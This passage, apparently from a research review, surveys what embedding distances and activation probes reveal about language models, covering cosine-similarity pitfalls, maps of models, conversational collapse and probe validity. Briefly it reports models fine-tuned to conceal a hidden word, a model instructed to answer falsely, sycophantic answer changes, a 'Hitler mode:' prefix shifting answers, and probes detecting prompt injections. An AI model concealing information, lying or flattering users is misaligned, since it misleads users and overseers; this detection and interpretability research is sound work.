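### Expert categories

Experts often group things by features that ordinary texts about them don't emphasize. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, tested this with posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health. They averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and compared the distances between these averages with distances based on a table of symptoms, where two communities are close if the conditions they discuss share many symptoms.

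Among the mental-health communities, the rank correlation was 0.54 for a small Qwen3 embedding model and 0.63 for a larger one. These correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.76 after Zhu and colleagues trained the models to recognize which community a post came from.

For all 28 communities, the original models had higher correlations, at 0.70 and 0.74. This is partly because the table lists no symptoms for communities about things like jokes or personal finance, so a model can score well just by separating these from the rest. Adjusting for writing style lowered the correlations only to 0.64 and 0.66, but adjusting for topics lowered them to 0.42 and 0.45.

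The embeddings partly matched the expert structure, and topics account for much of that match. Adjusting for topic may be too strict, since people with similar symptoms tend to write about similar things. Even so, researchers should check any clinical classification derived from embeddings against one that clinicians made.

### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argue in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can depend on choices that make no difference to what a model has learned. Their proof concerns linear matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to predict what people will like. The system gives each user and item a vector and predicts a user's score for an item from the dot product of their vectors.

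In an invented example, one can multiply the first number in every film's vector by ten and divide the first number in every user's vector by ten:

| | Film P | Film Q | User | User's scores for P and Q | Cosine of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Rescaled | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (0.2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.98 |

The predictions are identical, but the two films go from unrelated to nearly the same. In general, if the table X records which items each user chose, the model's predictions are

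XABᵀ = X(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ

where the rows of B are the item vectors and D is any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, which rescales each position separately. The predictions never depend on D, but the cosines between items do.

The regularization, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small, determines whether training settles the choice of D. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions. A penalty on the product, ‖ABᵀ‖², is the same for every D, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one extreme case, a permitted choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. With separate penalties, ‖XA‖² + ‖B‖², the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Even then, the unique cosines may not be the ones that best reflect similarity.

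The proof covers only these linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't prove it. They suggest, as one remedy, training on the cosine itself, and modern embedding models generally do this because their InfoNCE loss uses the cosine. Stretching their vectors would usually change the loss, so the stretching isn't arbitrary in the same way as in the linear models. The argument is a better reason for caution about a language model's own activations, which affect its predictions through dot products with word vectors.

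### Repairs and how they fared

Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions than to its negated ones. They tested the model on NevIR, a benchmark that gives a model two documents and two queries that differ in a negation and requires it to match both queries correctly. Retraining raised the model's score from 8 to 41 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The original model probably scored below chance because it often ranked the same document first for both queries.

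The improvement came with a drop in the average score on the general MTEB benchmark, from 58.8 to 57.1, and in the score for search, from 43.1 to 35.8. Better handling of negation also doesn't ensure that an embedding model matches the target language model more closely. If adding "not" barely changes the target's activations, an embedding model whose embeddings change a lot will match them less well.

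Replacing the cosine with another formula improves results little when the embedding model is purpose-built. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* compared 19 formulas on 19 models. For models with well-spread vectors, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.001. For models with crowded vectors, mostly plain language models, it raised the correlation by 0.055, from a low 0.324. Ai's proposed formula beat the cosine in 71 of 77 tests, but by an average of only 0.29 points on a 100-point scale.

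Some alternatives to cosine similarity don't change the ranking. One system that Frias audited projected its embeddings into a curved, hyperbolic space before measuring distances. Frias proves that for vectors of length 1, this always gives the same ranking as cosine similarity.

Frias tried three fixes for the deployed check and tested them on a second, separately written set of examples. Switching to one of the strongest embedding models gave a balanced accuracy of 0.433. Combining the cosine with word overlap scored 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second, because the relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two. The third fix was a model that reads both texts together and judges whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533.

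To remove the effect of topic, Li and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite each text on the same topic but without the property of interest, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. The idea is sensible, but they don't test it, and it depends on the rewriting model changing only the intended property.

**Pairwise judging.** A researcher can also show both texts to a large language model and ask whether they mean the same thing. Frias calls this approach promising but didn't test it. A capable model would very likely distinguish withholding a drug from administering it, but the failure of the smaller model that reads both texts is a reason to test any judge on new examples first. The number of judgments also grows quickly with the size of the collection: 2,000 texts require 2,000 embeddings but 1,999,000 pairwise judgments. A practical compromise is to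 use embeddings to find candidate pairs and a judge to check them.

### A test with matched pairs

Before relying on an embedding distance, a researcher can test it on the relation that matters for the study. Suppose the question is whether prompts ask for permitted or forbidden actions. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose about 100 original prompts of the kind under study. Frias's ten per cell left wide margins of error, and ten times as many would shrink them to about a third.
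2. Write four variants of each, as in the table about the customer records, with the same or the opposite relation in close or distant wording. Keep the topic and length the same in all four.
3. Measure the word overlap of every variant with its original. Within the close and distant groups, rewrite variants until those with the same relation and those with the opposite relation overlap equally. Do this before computing any embeddings, so that the scores can't influence the choice of examples.
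4. Have at least two people label the relation without seeing the scores, and drop the pairs they disagree on.
5. Embed everything and compute the AUROC for same against opposite relations, separately for close and distant wording.
6. Repeat the test on examples written by someone else.

An AUROC near 1 in both groups would support using the distance for this relation. An AUROC near 0.5 means the distance gives almost no information about the relation, even if the model scores well on general benchmarks. If both AUROCs are high but the cosines differ greatly between the two groups, the researcher can compare texts with similar amounts of shared wording but shouldn't apply one threshold to all of them.

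The same pairs can also test an open-weight target model, with cosines between its activations in place of the embedding cosines.

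## What can embeddings reveal about a model that cannot be opened?

Researchers who can't see inside a model can still embed its answers. They have used these embeddings to map collections of models, follow long conversations, predict shared mistakes and score creativity. In each case, researchers have checked the distances against other evidence, with very mixed results.

### A map of models from their answers

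The data kernel perspective space places each model as a point on a map, so that models with similar answers lie close together. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, describe the method for n models and m questions:

1. Put every question to every model r times.
2. Turn each answer into a vector, using the same embedding model throughout.
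3. For each model and question, average the r vectors.
4. Collect model i's averages in a table μ(i) with one row per question, and compute for every pair of models

Δ[i,j] = (1/m) ‖μ(i) − μ(j)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

5. Place the models by multidimensional scaling, which looks for points z₁, …, zₙ whose distances match Δ as closely as possible, by minimizing

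Σ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Δ[i,j])²

Suppose three models answer a question about investing savings and a question about what to cook, twice each, and the embedding model returns vectors of only two numbers:

| Model | Savings: two answers | Average | Cooking: two answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0) |
| B | (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
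| C | (0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

A and B have the same average for savings, and their averages for cooking are √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 apart, so Δ[A,B] = ½ √(0² + 1²) = 0.5. B and C differ only on savings, also by 1, so Δ[B,C] is 0.5 too. A and C differ by 1 on both questions, so Δ[A,C] = ½ √(1² + 1²) ≈ 0.71. A map with B at (0, 0), A at (0.5, 0) and C at (0, 0.5) matches all three distances. Rotating, mirroring or shifting the map preserves these distances, so "left" and "up" have no meaning by themselves.

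The map depends heavily on the questions. A researcher who asked only about savings would find A and B at the same point, and one who asked only about cooking would find B and C at the same point.

Averaging the answers also discards information. Model A's cooking answers average (0.6, 0). A model that answered (1, 0) four times out of five and the opposite, (−1, 0), once would have the same average, so the method would not distinguish the two models on that question.

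### What more answers can guarantee

With only a few repeats, the averages are noisy. The exact average answers would give the true map. Acharyya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of models and questions, the distances on the estimated map approach those on the true map as the number of repeats, r, grows along some sequence of values. They extend the result to growing numbers of questions and models, as long as the variance of the answers, averaged over the questions, becomes small compared with r.

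The result for growing numbers of questions is weaker than it sounds, because the formula divides by m. If the embedding vectors have length 1, two averages can be at most 2 apart, so Δ can't exceed 2/√m. That limit is 0.2 for 100 questions and 0.02 for 10,000. All the distances shrink towards zero as the researcher adds questions, so a guarantee that the error also shrinks to zero is not very informative. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) divides by √m instead, which avoids the problem. For a fixed set of questions, the choice of divisor affects only the scale of the map.

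The 2026 paper also bounds the error when the number of answers is finite. Its main bound stays useful as the collection of models grows only if the number of repeats grows faster than the square of the number of models. That would require many answers, since the researcher needs n × m × r in total.

A rough estimate of the noise is easy to make. If c is the average cosine between repeated answers by one model to one question, then the averages of two separate batches of r answers differ by an expected squared distance of

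2(1 − c)/r

For c = 0.8 and r = 10, this is 0.04, so two batches from the same model would typically be about 0.2 apart. With one answer per batch, they would be about 0.63 apart. Someone comparing this month's version of a closed model with last month's should therefore first split one version's answers into two batches to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

The theorems don't cover which questions to ask or which embedding model to use. If changing "must" to "should" hardly moves an embedding, then even the true map barely separates a model that writes "must" from one that writes "should", and collecting more answers can't fix this.

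### What the maps have predicted

If positions on the map carry useful information, they should predict facts about the models that the researcher learned in some other way. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning 50 copies of one Llama model, each on 500 questions and answers from a web forum. For half of the copies, the training data included some material on politics and government, which stood in for sensitive information.

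A simple classifier then used the map to predict which models had seen the political material. It did about as well when the map came from ten questions about politics as when it came from 50 questions on subjects that appeared in none of the training data. A model's position on the map also reflected how much political material it had seen, with a rank correlation of 0.42 when the map came from ten questions about politics and 0.08 when it came from ten unrelated ones.

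In another test, Helm and colleagues mapped 58 models and predicted how toxic or biased each model's answers were from the score of its nearest neighbour on the map. With enough questions, this worked better than using the scores of a model's known relatives, such as the model it was fine-tuned from.

The experiments used only one answer per question, far fewer than the theorems require. The resulting noise may have done little harm. If all the models' answers vary about equally, noise adds a similar amount to every squared distance, so the nearest models mostly stay nearest.

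These are good results for a method that needs only text, but the classifier also needs other models whose training data is known. In the first test, those models were near-copies of the model in question. Nobody outside OpenAI has 49 near-copies of GPT-6 Astra, so finding out whether its training data included a particular kind of document would be much harder.

### Conversations that stop moving

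Embeddings can also track how a model's output changes over time. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, researchers had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They ran this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They then embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and measured each block's distance from the first.

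The conversations' distance from their starting point grew early on and then levelled off. In the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first block was only 0.192, although the models kept introducing new words. The researchers compared this with equal amounts of text from people discussing the same topics on Reddit, where the distances were 0.140 higher on average.

A distance that levels off shows that a conversation has stopped moving away from its start, but not that its range of ideas is shrinking. To measure the range, the researchers used the Vendi score, which uses the similarities between texts to estimate how many distinct meanings they contain. The score, scaled for the number of texts, fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the conversations (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). This is some evidence that the range of meaning narrowed, but the evidence for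 the levelling off is stronger.

The researchers also tested whether the distances track similarity in meaning. They drew 200 pairs of blocks, 40 from each fifth of the range of distances, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to rate how similar each pair was in meaning, from 1 to 5. Neither judge saw the distances or knew which model had written the text. The rank correlation between distance and rated similarity was −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5. The judges gave the same rating to 68 per cent of the pairs.

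Few users of embedding distances run a check as good as this one, but it leaves some doubt. The only two judges were language models. The pairs also mixed text from different models and runs, which may differ in obvious ways, whereas the main finding concerns small movements within one conversation. Claude's ratings of whether two blocks shared a topic correlated with the distances about as strongly (−0.731) as its ratings of overall meaning did, so the distances may mostly reflect topic.

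The study also includes two cases where the distances would have misled anyone who didn't read the transcripts. In one, the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 2. Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the distance from the first block fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The models were writing broken fragments of text, which the embedding model apparently placed close together. In the other, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward varied output. The distance between separate runs rose significantly, as it had with no other intervention, but the model was repeating nonsense that differed from run to run.

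### Shared mistakes in 38 models

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* reports that embedding models' answers to ordinary questions and choosing models whose answers differ in meaning worked poorly as a way to find models that make different mistakes. Such models are useful when several models vote on an answer or check each other's work.

The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the semantic distance between each pair of models as the average embedding distance between their answers. They then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks and compared how often each pair chose the same wrong answer with how often they would by chance.

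They also tried a measure that uses no embedding model. If C(x) is the length of text x after a compression program has shortened it, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

compression distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 200 and 250 bytes separately and to 380 bytes together. Their distance is (380 − 200)/250 = 0.72. Answers with phrases or structure in common compress better together, which makes the distance smaller. Length and the mix of characters also affect the distance, so the researchers shuffled the bytes within every answer, measured the distances again, and removed whatever the shuffled distances could predict, leaving the part that depends on the order of the text.

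The table gives correlations with shared wrong answers, averaged over the ten benchmarks, with the models' accuracy held fixed. A negative number means models whose answers differ more share fewer mistakes.

| Embedding model | Semantic distance | Semantic distance, with the compression measure held fixed | Compression measure, with semantic distance held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | −0.019 | +0.160 | −0.216 |
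| text-embedding-3-small | −0.093 | +0.054 | −0.128 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | −0.106 | +0.024 | −0.106 |

Semantic distance by itself predicts shared mistakes weakly or not at all. When the compression measure is held constant, greater semantic distance is no longer associated with fewer shared mistakes, and for the oldest embedding model it is associated with more.

The positive numbers are easy to overinterpret. The two measures rank pairs of models similarly, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.85, so holding one fixed leaves little variation in the other. The result also depends on how the researchers define the compression measure. When they removed each model's own typical level from it, semantic distance kept a small useful correlation of −0.063 to −0.105.

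The researchers also tested groups of five models that answered by majority vote. Groups chosen for diversity on the compression measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Choosing groups for semantic diversity reduced wrong answers by only 0.26 to 0.48 per 100.

All three embedding models ranked the 703 pairs of models similarly, with the correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 mentioned earlier. This agreement shows that the measure is reliable, but not that it is valid. Without the benchmark results, it could easily have been mistaken for evidence that semantic distance was a sound measure of how different the compared models were.

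The validity of embedding distances also depends on what they are used to measure. They measured judged similarity well in the study of conversations but were a poor guide to shared mistakes here. Lack of access to the models' internals does not explain this failure, since the compression measure also uses only the text of the answers.

### Predicting an answer from nearby questions

A researcher can also embed the questions and check whether a model gives similar answers to nearby ones. Ho tried this with models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen1.5, which suggests the experiment dates from around 2024.

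Each question asked whether the model would make a statement such as "It's important to be kind to others". The statements covered traits such as agreeableness, political views and appetite for risk. Ho embedded each statement and predicted the log probability of the model's answer from the log probabilities for the most similar statements, giving closer ones more weight.

The predictions correlated strongly with the actual answers across models of different sizes, partly because many statements had near-duplicates. When Ho excluded neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.9, correlations above 0.85 fell by about 0.02, and those below 0.7 fell by about 0.10. Excluding neighbours above 0.8 lowered the correlations by about 0.20. Even then, for all but one model, the model's answers to similar questions predicted its answer better than other models' answers to the same question did.

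The method stopped working well for most models when Ho put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of each question and used the answers to the ordinary questions to predict the new answers. The average cosine with the nearest ordinary question fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7. Some correlations were negative, mostly for traits such as agreeableness, where the prefix changed the answers a lot. The predictions mostly still worked for traits where the prefix changed the answers little.

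The lower cosine was therefore a useful warning that a prediction might fail, but it reflected only the change in the question. Adding a harmless phrase to the start of each question might lower the cosine just as much without changing any answers.

Ho also replaced the embeddings with the target models' own activations at layer 0, before the layers have done any processing. These gave worse predictions than the embeddings on the ordinary questions. They did well on the questions with the added words, but in that test the stored answers also came from questions with those words, which makes the task much easier. So the experiment doesn't show that activations handle such changes better than embeddings.

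### Do distances measure creativity?

Psychologists sometimes measure creativity with the Divergent Association Task, in which a person names ten nouns that are as different in meaning from each other as possible. The score is 100 times the average embedding distance between the nouns. Researchers now give the same test to language models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compares the test scores of 55 models with benchmarks of creative writing, variety in repeated answers, combining unrelated ideas, and proposing scientific ideas. Each comparison includes only the models with a score on that benchmark.

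More capable models tend to write better stories, so a test could predict creative writing just by measuring general ability. So Schapiro and colleagues also calculated how well each test predicted the part of a benchmark score that MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, couldn't explain.

The Divergent Association Task predicted creative writing well. Its scores correlated with three writing benchmarks at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61, and at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68 after the adjustment. A test that measures distances along chains of associated words had correlations of 0.71 to 0.76 before the adjustment, but only two of the three were significant after it.

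None of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's repeated answers were. The Divergent Association Task's correlations with two benchmarks of variety were 0.30 and 0.06. Several comparisons in the study used fewer than 25 models, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

The test may fail here because a model can fill each list with very different words while repeating some of them from list to list. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score on the Divergent Association Task, yet 39 of its 40 lists included the word "quasar". In five models tested before and after training to follow instructions, that training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of distinct words across 40 lists from 296 to 97.

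The embedding distance between parts of one answer and the distance between repeated answers can move in opposite directions. A researcher who wants to know how repetitive a closed model is should compare the embeddings of its repeated answers with each other before averaging them.

A high score on the word test doesn't require creativity. A simple program that keeps adding the most distant available word scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. After the adjustment for general ability, no test significantly predicted more than one of the four kinds of creative performance. The distance between a model's words therefore gives some support to a claim about its likely creative writing, but not nearly enough to call it "more creative" than another model.

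### From answers to internal organization

All of these studies show how particular models answered particular questions, as measured with a particular embedding model. Inferring from this behaviour how a model arranges texts internally is a further step, and the experiments on mapping models illustrate how that step could go wrong.

In one of those experiments, Acharyya and colleagues mapped up to 50 "models" that were all the same Llama model. They differed only in a sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher that came before every question. Some of these sentences praised Fisher's work, and others criticized his views on eugenics. The points on the map were clearly separate. Such a map is useful for learning how a system behaves with a particular instruction, but its distances do not reflect any difference in weights. Maps of commercial chatbots have the same problem, because hidden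 instructions from the provider can also move the points.

Conversely, models that give the same answers can have different internal distances, as in the earlier example where "flour", "delicious" and "income" were the near-certain next words in both models.

We can still learn something about a model's internals from its behaviour. In open models, forced choices between words matched the activations much better than free associations did. A carefully designed task might therefore recover part of how a closed model arranges words internally, but we could not confirm this without access to the model's activations.

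## When does reading the internal state answer what embeddings cannot?

An embedding model does not run the target model, so researchers cannot use embedding distances to answer questions that depend on what happens inside the target. They need the target's activations to find out what information it represents but does not output, which of several relations between two texts it represents, and what causes its answers.

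### What a model holds but does not say

If a language model answers a question a thousand times and is always wrong, embeddings of those answers can only represent wrong answers. The model's activations may still contain information about the right one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from a model and had a language model judge which were correct. If the right answer never came up, they added it to the list. They then scored every answer and measured the model's knowledge as

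K = (pairs where the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

If one correct answer outscores two of four wrong ones, K is 0.5.

The external scores used only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of generating "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations for the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues had trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

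The probe revealed more knowledge than any external score in all three models tested. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, and was 14 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 57 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *LUMOS* (2026) describes such an "expression gap" as a consistent finding of studies that probe activations.

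The 40 per cent figure probably overstates how much is hidden, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the external scores were not. A classifier trained on the token probabilities would have been a fairer comparison.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a case where embeddings are certain to fail. It used 20 models, each fine-tuned to conceal a word such as "moon" or "flag". Linear probes could identify the word a model was hiding, even when all the models' activations came from the same text or from text unrelated to the word. An embedding model gives identical texts identical vectors, so the distance between them is always 0. However, only four models shared each word, so the probes may partly have learned to recognize individual models.

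### Two kinds of similarity between numbers

The numbers 1999 and 2000 are close in value, but they share no digit in the same position. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, measured both kinds of similarity. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For value, they used

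distance = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

which, for positive numbers, is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger.

| Pair | Edit distance | Edit distance divided by 4 | Distance by value | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 and 2000 | 4 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 1999 and 9999 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The two pairs are opposites, but a distance that blends digits and value equally makes them look almost the same. Nobody could recover the two relations from that distance alone.

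Marjieh and colleagues first asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, and looked for both relations in their answers. On average, value and edit distance together explained 73 per cent of the variance in the ratings, value alone 61 per cent, and edit distance alone 21 per cent. The share explained by edit distance alone rose to 31 per cent when the prompt marked the numbers as strings of characters and fell to 16 per cent when it marked them as integers. So a well-designed question can reveal some of this structure without access to the model's internal state.

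They then trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Both read the last token's activation at layer 25 while the model was processing a request to compare two numbers. One probe learned to predict distance by value and the other edit distance, from 9,500 pairs. These are their correlations with each distance over 250,000 combinations of numbers below 500:

| Probe | Correlation with distance by value | Correlation with edit distance |
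|---|---|---|
| Trained on value | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| Trained on digits | 0.527 | 0.650 |

The probes only partly separate the two distances. Some overlap is unavoidable because the distances correlate at 0.266. If each probe had tracked only its own distance plus unrelated noise, its correlation with the other distance would have been about 0.24 for the value probe and 0.17 for the digit probe. The digit probe's actual correlation with value distance is 0.527, far above 0.17, so it also picks up a lot about value.

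The same two probes might also work if trained on an embedding model's vectors, but they would show what the embedding model encodes about numbers, not what Llama encodes. Plain embedding distances are an especially poor choice here, since the 13 embedding models that Deng and colleagues tested had an average score exactly at chance on four-digit integers.

Similarity between digits may also affect models' decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between test tubes with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was about 785. On problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube whose digits were more similar to the target's, rather than the one closer in value, 37 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 0.02 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't alter the activations, so they can't say whether the digit information the probe found caused Llama's mistakes.

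### Probes against outside text classifiers

For many practical questions, a researcher could train a classifier on either the target model's activations or the text itself. In November 2026, Alpman and Altun compared the two in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo). Using each model as source and each of the others as target gives 30 directed pairs.

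Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for one class of prompts from the average for the other, and scores a new prompt by how far its activation lies along that direction. To move a probe to another model, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on 600 unlabelled sentences, so the target model needed no labels.

The table compares the AUROC of these transferred probes with that of two outside classifiers on the first 12 pairs of models. One classifier used weighted word counts, and the other used vectors from MiniLM-L12, a small multilingual embedding model. The table also includes the score of a probe trained directly on the target model. A prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions.

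| Task | Word counts | MiniLM | Transferred probe | Target's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections like those in training | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Prompt injections in Turkish | – | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Prompt injections from another dataset | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Harmful requests (JBB-Behaviors) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
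| Injections in documents of about 4,000 tokens | 0.84 | – | 0.72–0.76 | 0.77 |

On familiar data, the outside classifiers did slightly better than the transferred probes. MiniLM also did slightly better on Turkish prompts, and simple word counts clearly beat the probes on long documents, for reasons Alpman and Altun couldn't establish. When wording became a less reliable guide, the outside classifiers did much worse than the probes. On 100 harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, word counts falsely flagged 22 per cent, MiniLM 43 per cent, and the transferred probe none.

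This is good evidence that probes are useful in practice, but it doesn't settle whether activations beat embeddings in general. MiniLM is far smaller than the probed models, so a classifier built on Qwen3-Embedding-8B would be a much fairer comparison and might close most of the gap. But the MiniLM baseline did use a trained classifier, and comparing raw embedding distances would probably have done worse.

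All the labels in the table also describe the prompt. Whether a request is harmful, for example, doesn't depend on which model reads it, so a good enough outside reader could in principle predict these labels as well as any probe.

Sycophancy is different because the label recorded whether a particular model changed its answer to agree with the user. On prompts where the user's bias went against the model's own answer, two models had the same label only 70 per cent of the time. One score per prompt can't be right for both models when their labels differ, so an outside classifier would need to learn from each model's behaviour separately.

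The transferred probes had the same difficulty. On sycophancy, the AUROC of the simple probes fell from 0.78 on their original model to 0.71 on another, and that of the logistic regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. For the simple probes, nearly all the loss on prompts with an opposing bias came from differences between the models' labels rather than a failure of the rotation. Over all the prompts, the rotation seemed to matter more. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, so the exact split is uncertain.

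Other studies also find that text alone can give much of the accuracy that probes do. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognize which of ten emotions a description expressed. The best probe was 63.6 per cent accurate, compared with 54.6 per cent for a classifier based on word counts and 10 per cent for guessing. Word counts alone therefore gave about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to label the steps in models' written reasoning. The probes did better overall in three models, but word counts were slightly better at identifying steps that break a problem into parts, because those steps use stock phrases.

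A researcher can use both sources. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with separate language models that read the text, and many of these combinations performed better than either part alone.

### Decodable information may not be used

A probe's success shows only that somebody can decode a property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that activations may contain information that the rest of the model never uses, left over from earlier processing.

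Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing its activations and checking whether its answer changes. For example, an activation might be (3, 2), and a probe for food might read the first number. The researcher sets that number to 0 and lets the model continue from (0, 2). If the answer changes, the model was probably using something encoded in that number. If it doesn't, either the model wasn't using it or another activation holds a copy.

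Someone with only text access can also run experiments by changing the prompt. These show which words affect the answer. But changing one word can alter thousands of numbers inside the model, and embeddings of the prompts don't show which of those changes affected the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such an intervention on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to give false answers about factual statements. They started from an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation into learned features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly small changes in each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

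They then removed sets of features from the activation:

new activation = old activation − Σ (feature's strength × feature's direction)

| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's score a lot but rarely changed the model's answer. In a stricter test, the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the features shared by the probe and the model flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for the probe-only features. This difference was smaller than in the first test, and the shared features had an advantage because the researchers had picked them partly for their effect on the answer. The result still shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to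 what drives the model's answers.

How well a probe can read information from a model's internal state can be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects flipped predictions, even though probes could read little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those vectors, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

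Interventions also have limits, because it is hard to guarantee that one removes all of the target information and nothing else, a requirement cited by Tiwari and colleagues. They checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flipped answers didn't come from a broken model.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the problem that a powerful probe with enough examples can learn a task that the model doesn't solve. For example, a probe trained to label words as nouns or verbs could memorize that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then score well even if the model's activations encoded only the identity of each word and nothing about grammar.

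Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every word a random label, so that "table" might always be category 7 and "eat" always category 2. Language offers no pattern to find, and a probe can succeed only by memorizing. They then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. Another that scores 95 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 25 points, so its result is much better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found simple linear probes more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy. In one case, probes had similar accuracy on a language model's activations and on random representations, but their selectivity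 was much higher on the activations.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, which rewards memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

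The method remains useful when researchers design the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Such a probe could score well just by detecting the position and predicting that position's usual success rate. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat this control's AUROC, by an average of about 0.26 in a Qwen model and 0.28 in a Llama model.

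Probes also need labels, although sometimes only a few. For Alpman and Altun's four main tasks, between 4 and 57 labelled examples from the target model were enough to match a transferred probe. If the target model is fine-tuned, the probe may need to be refitted. More seriously, someone has to decide in advance what to look for.

### Turning activations into text

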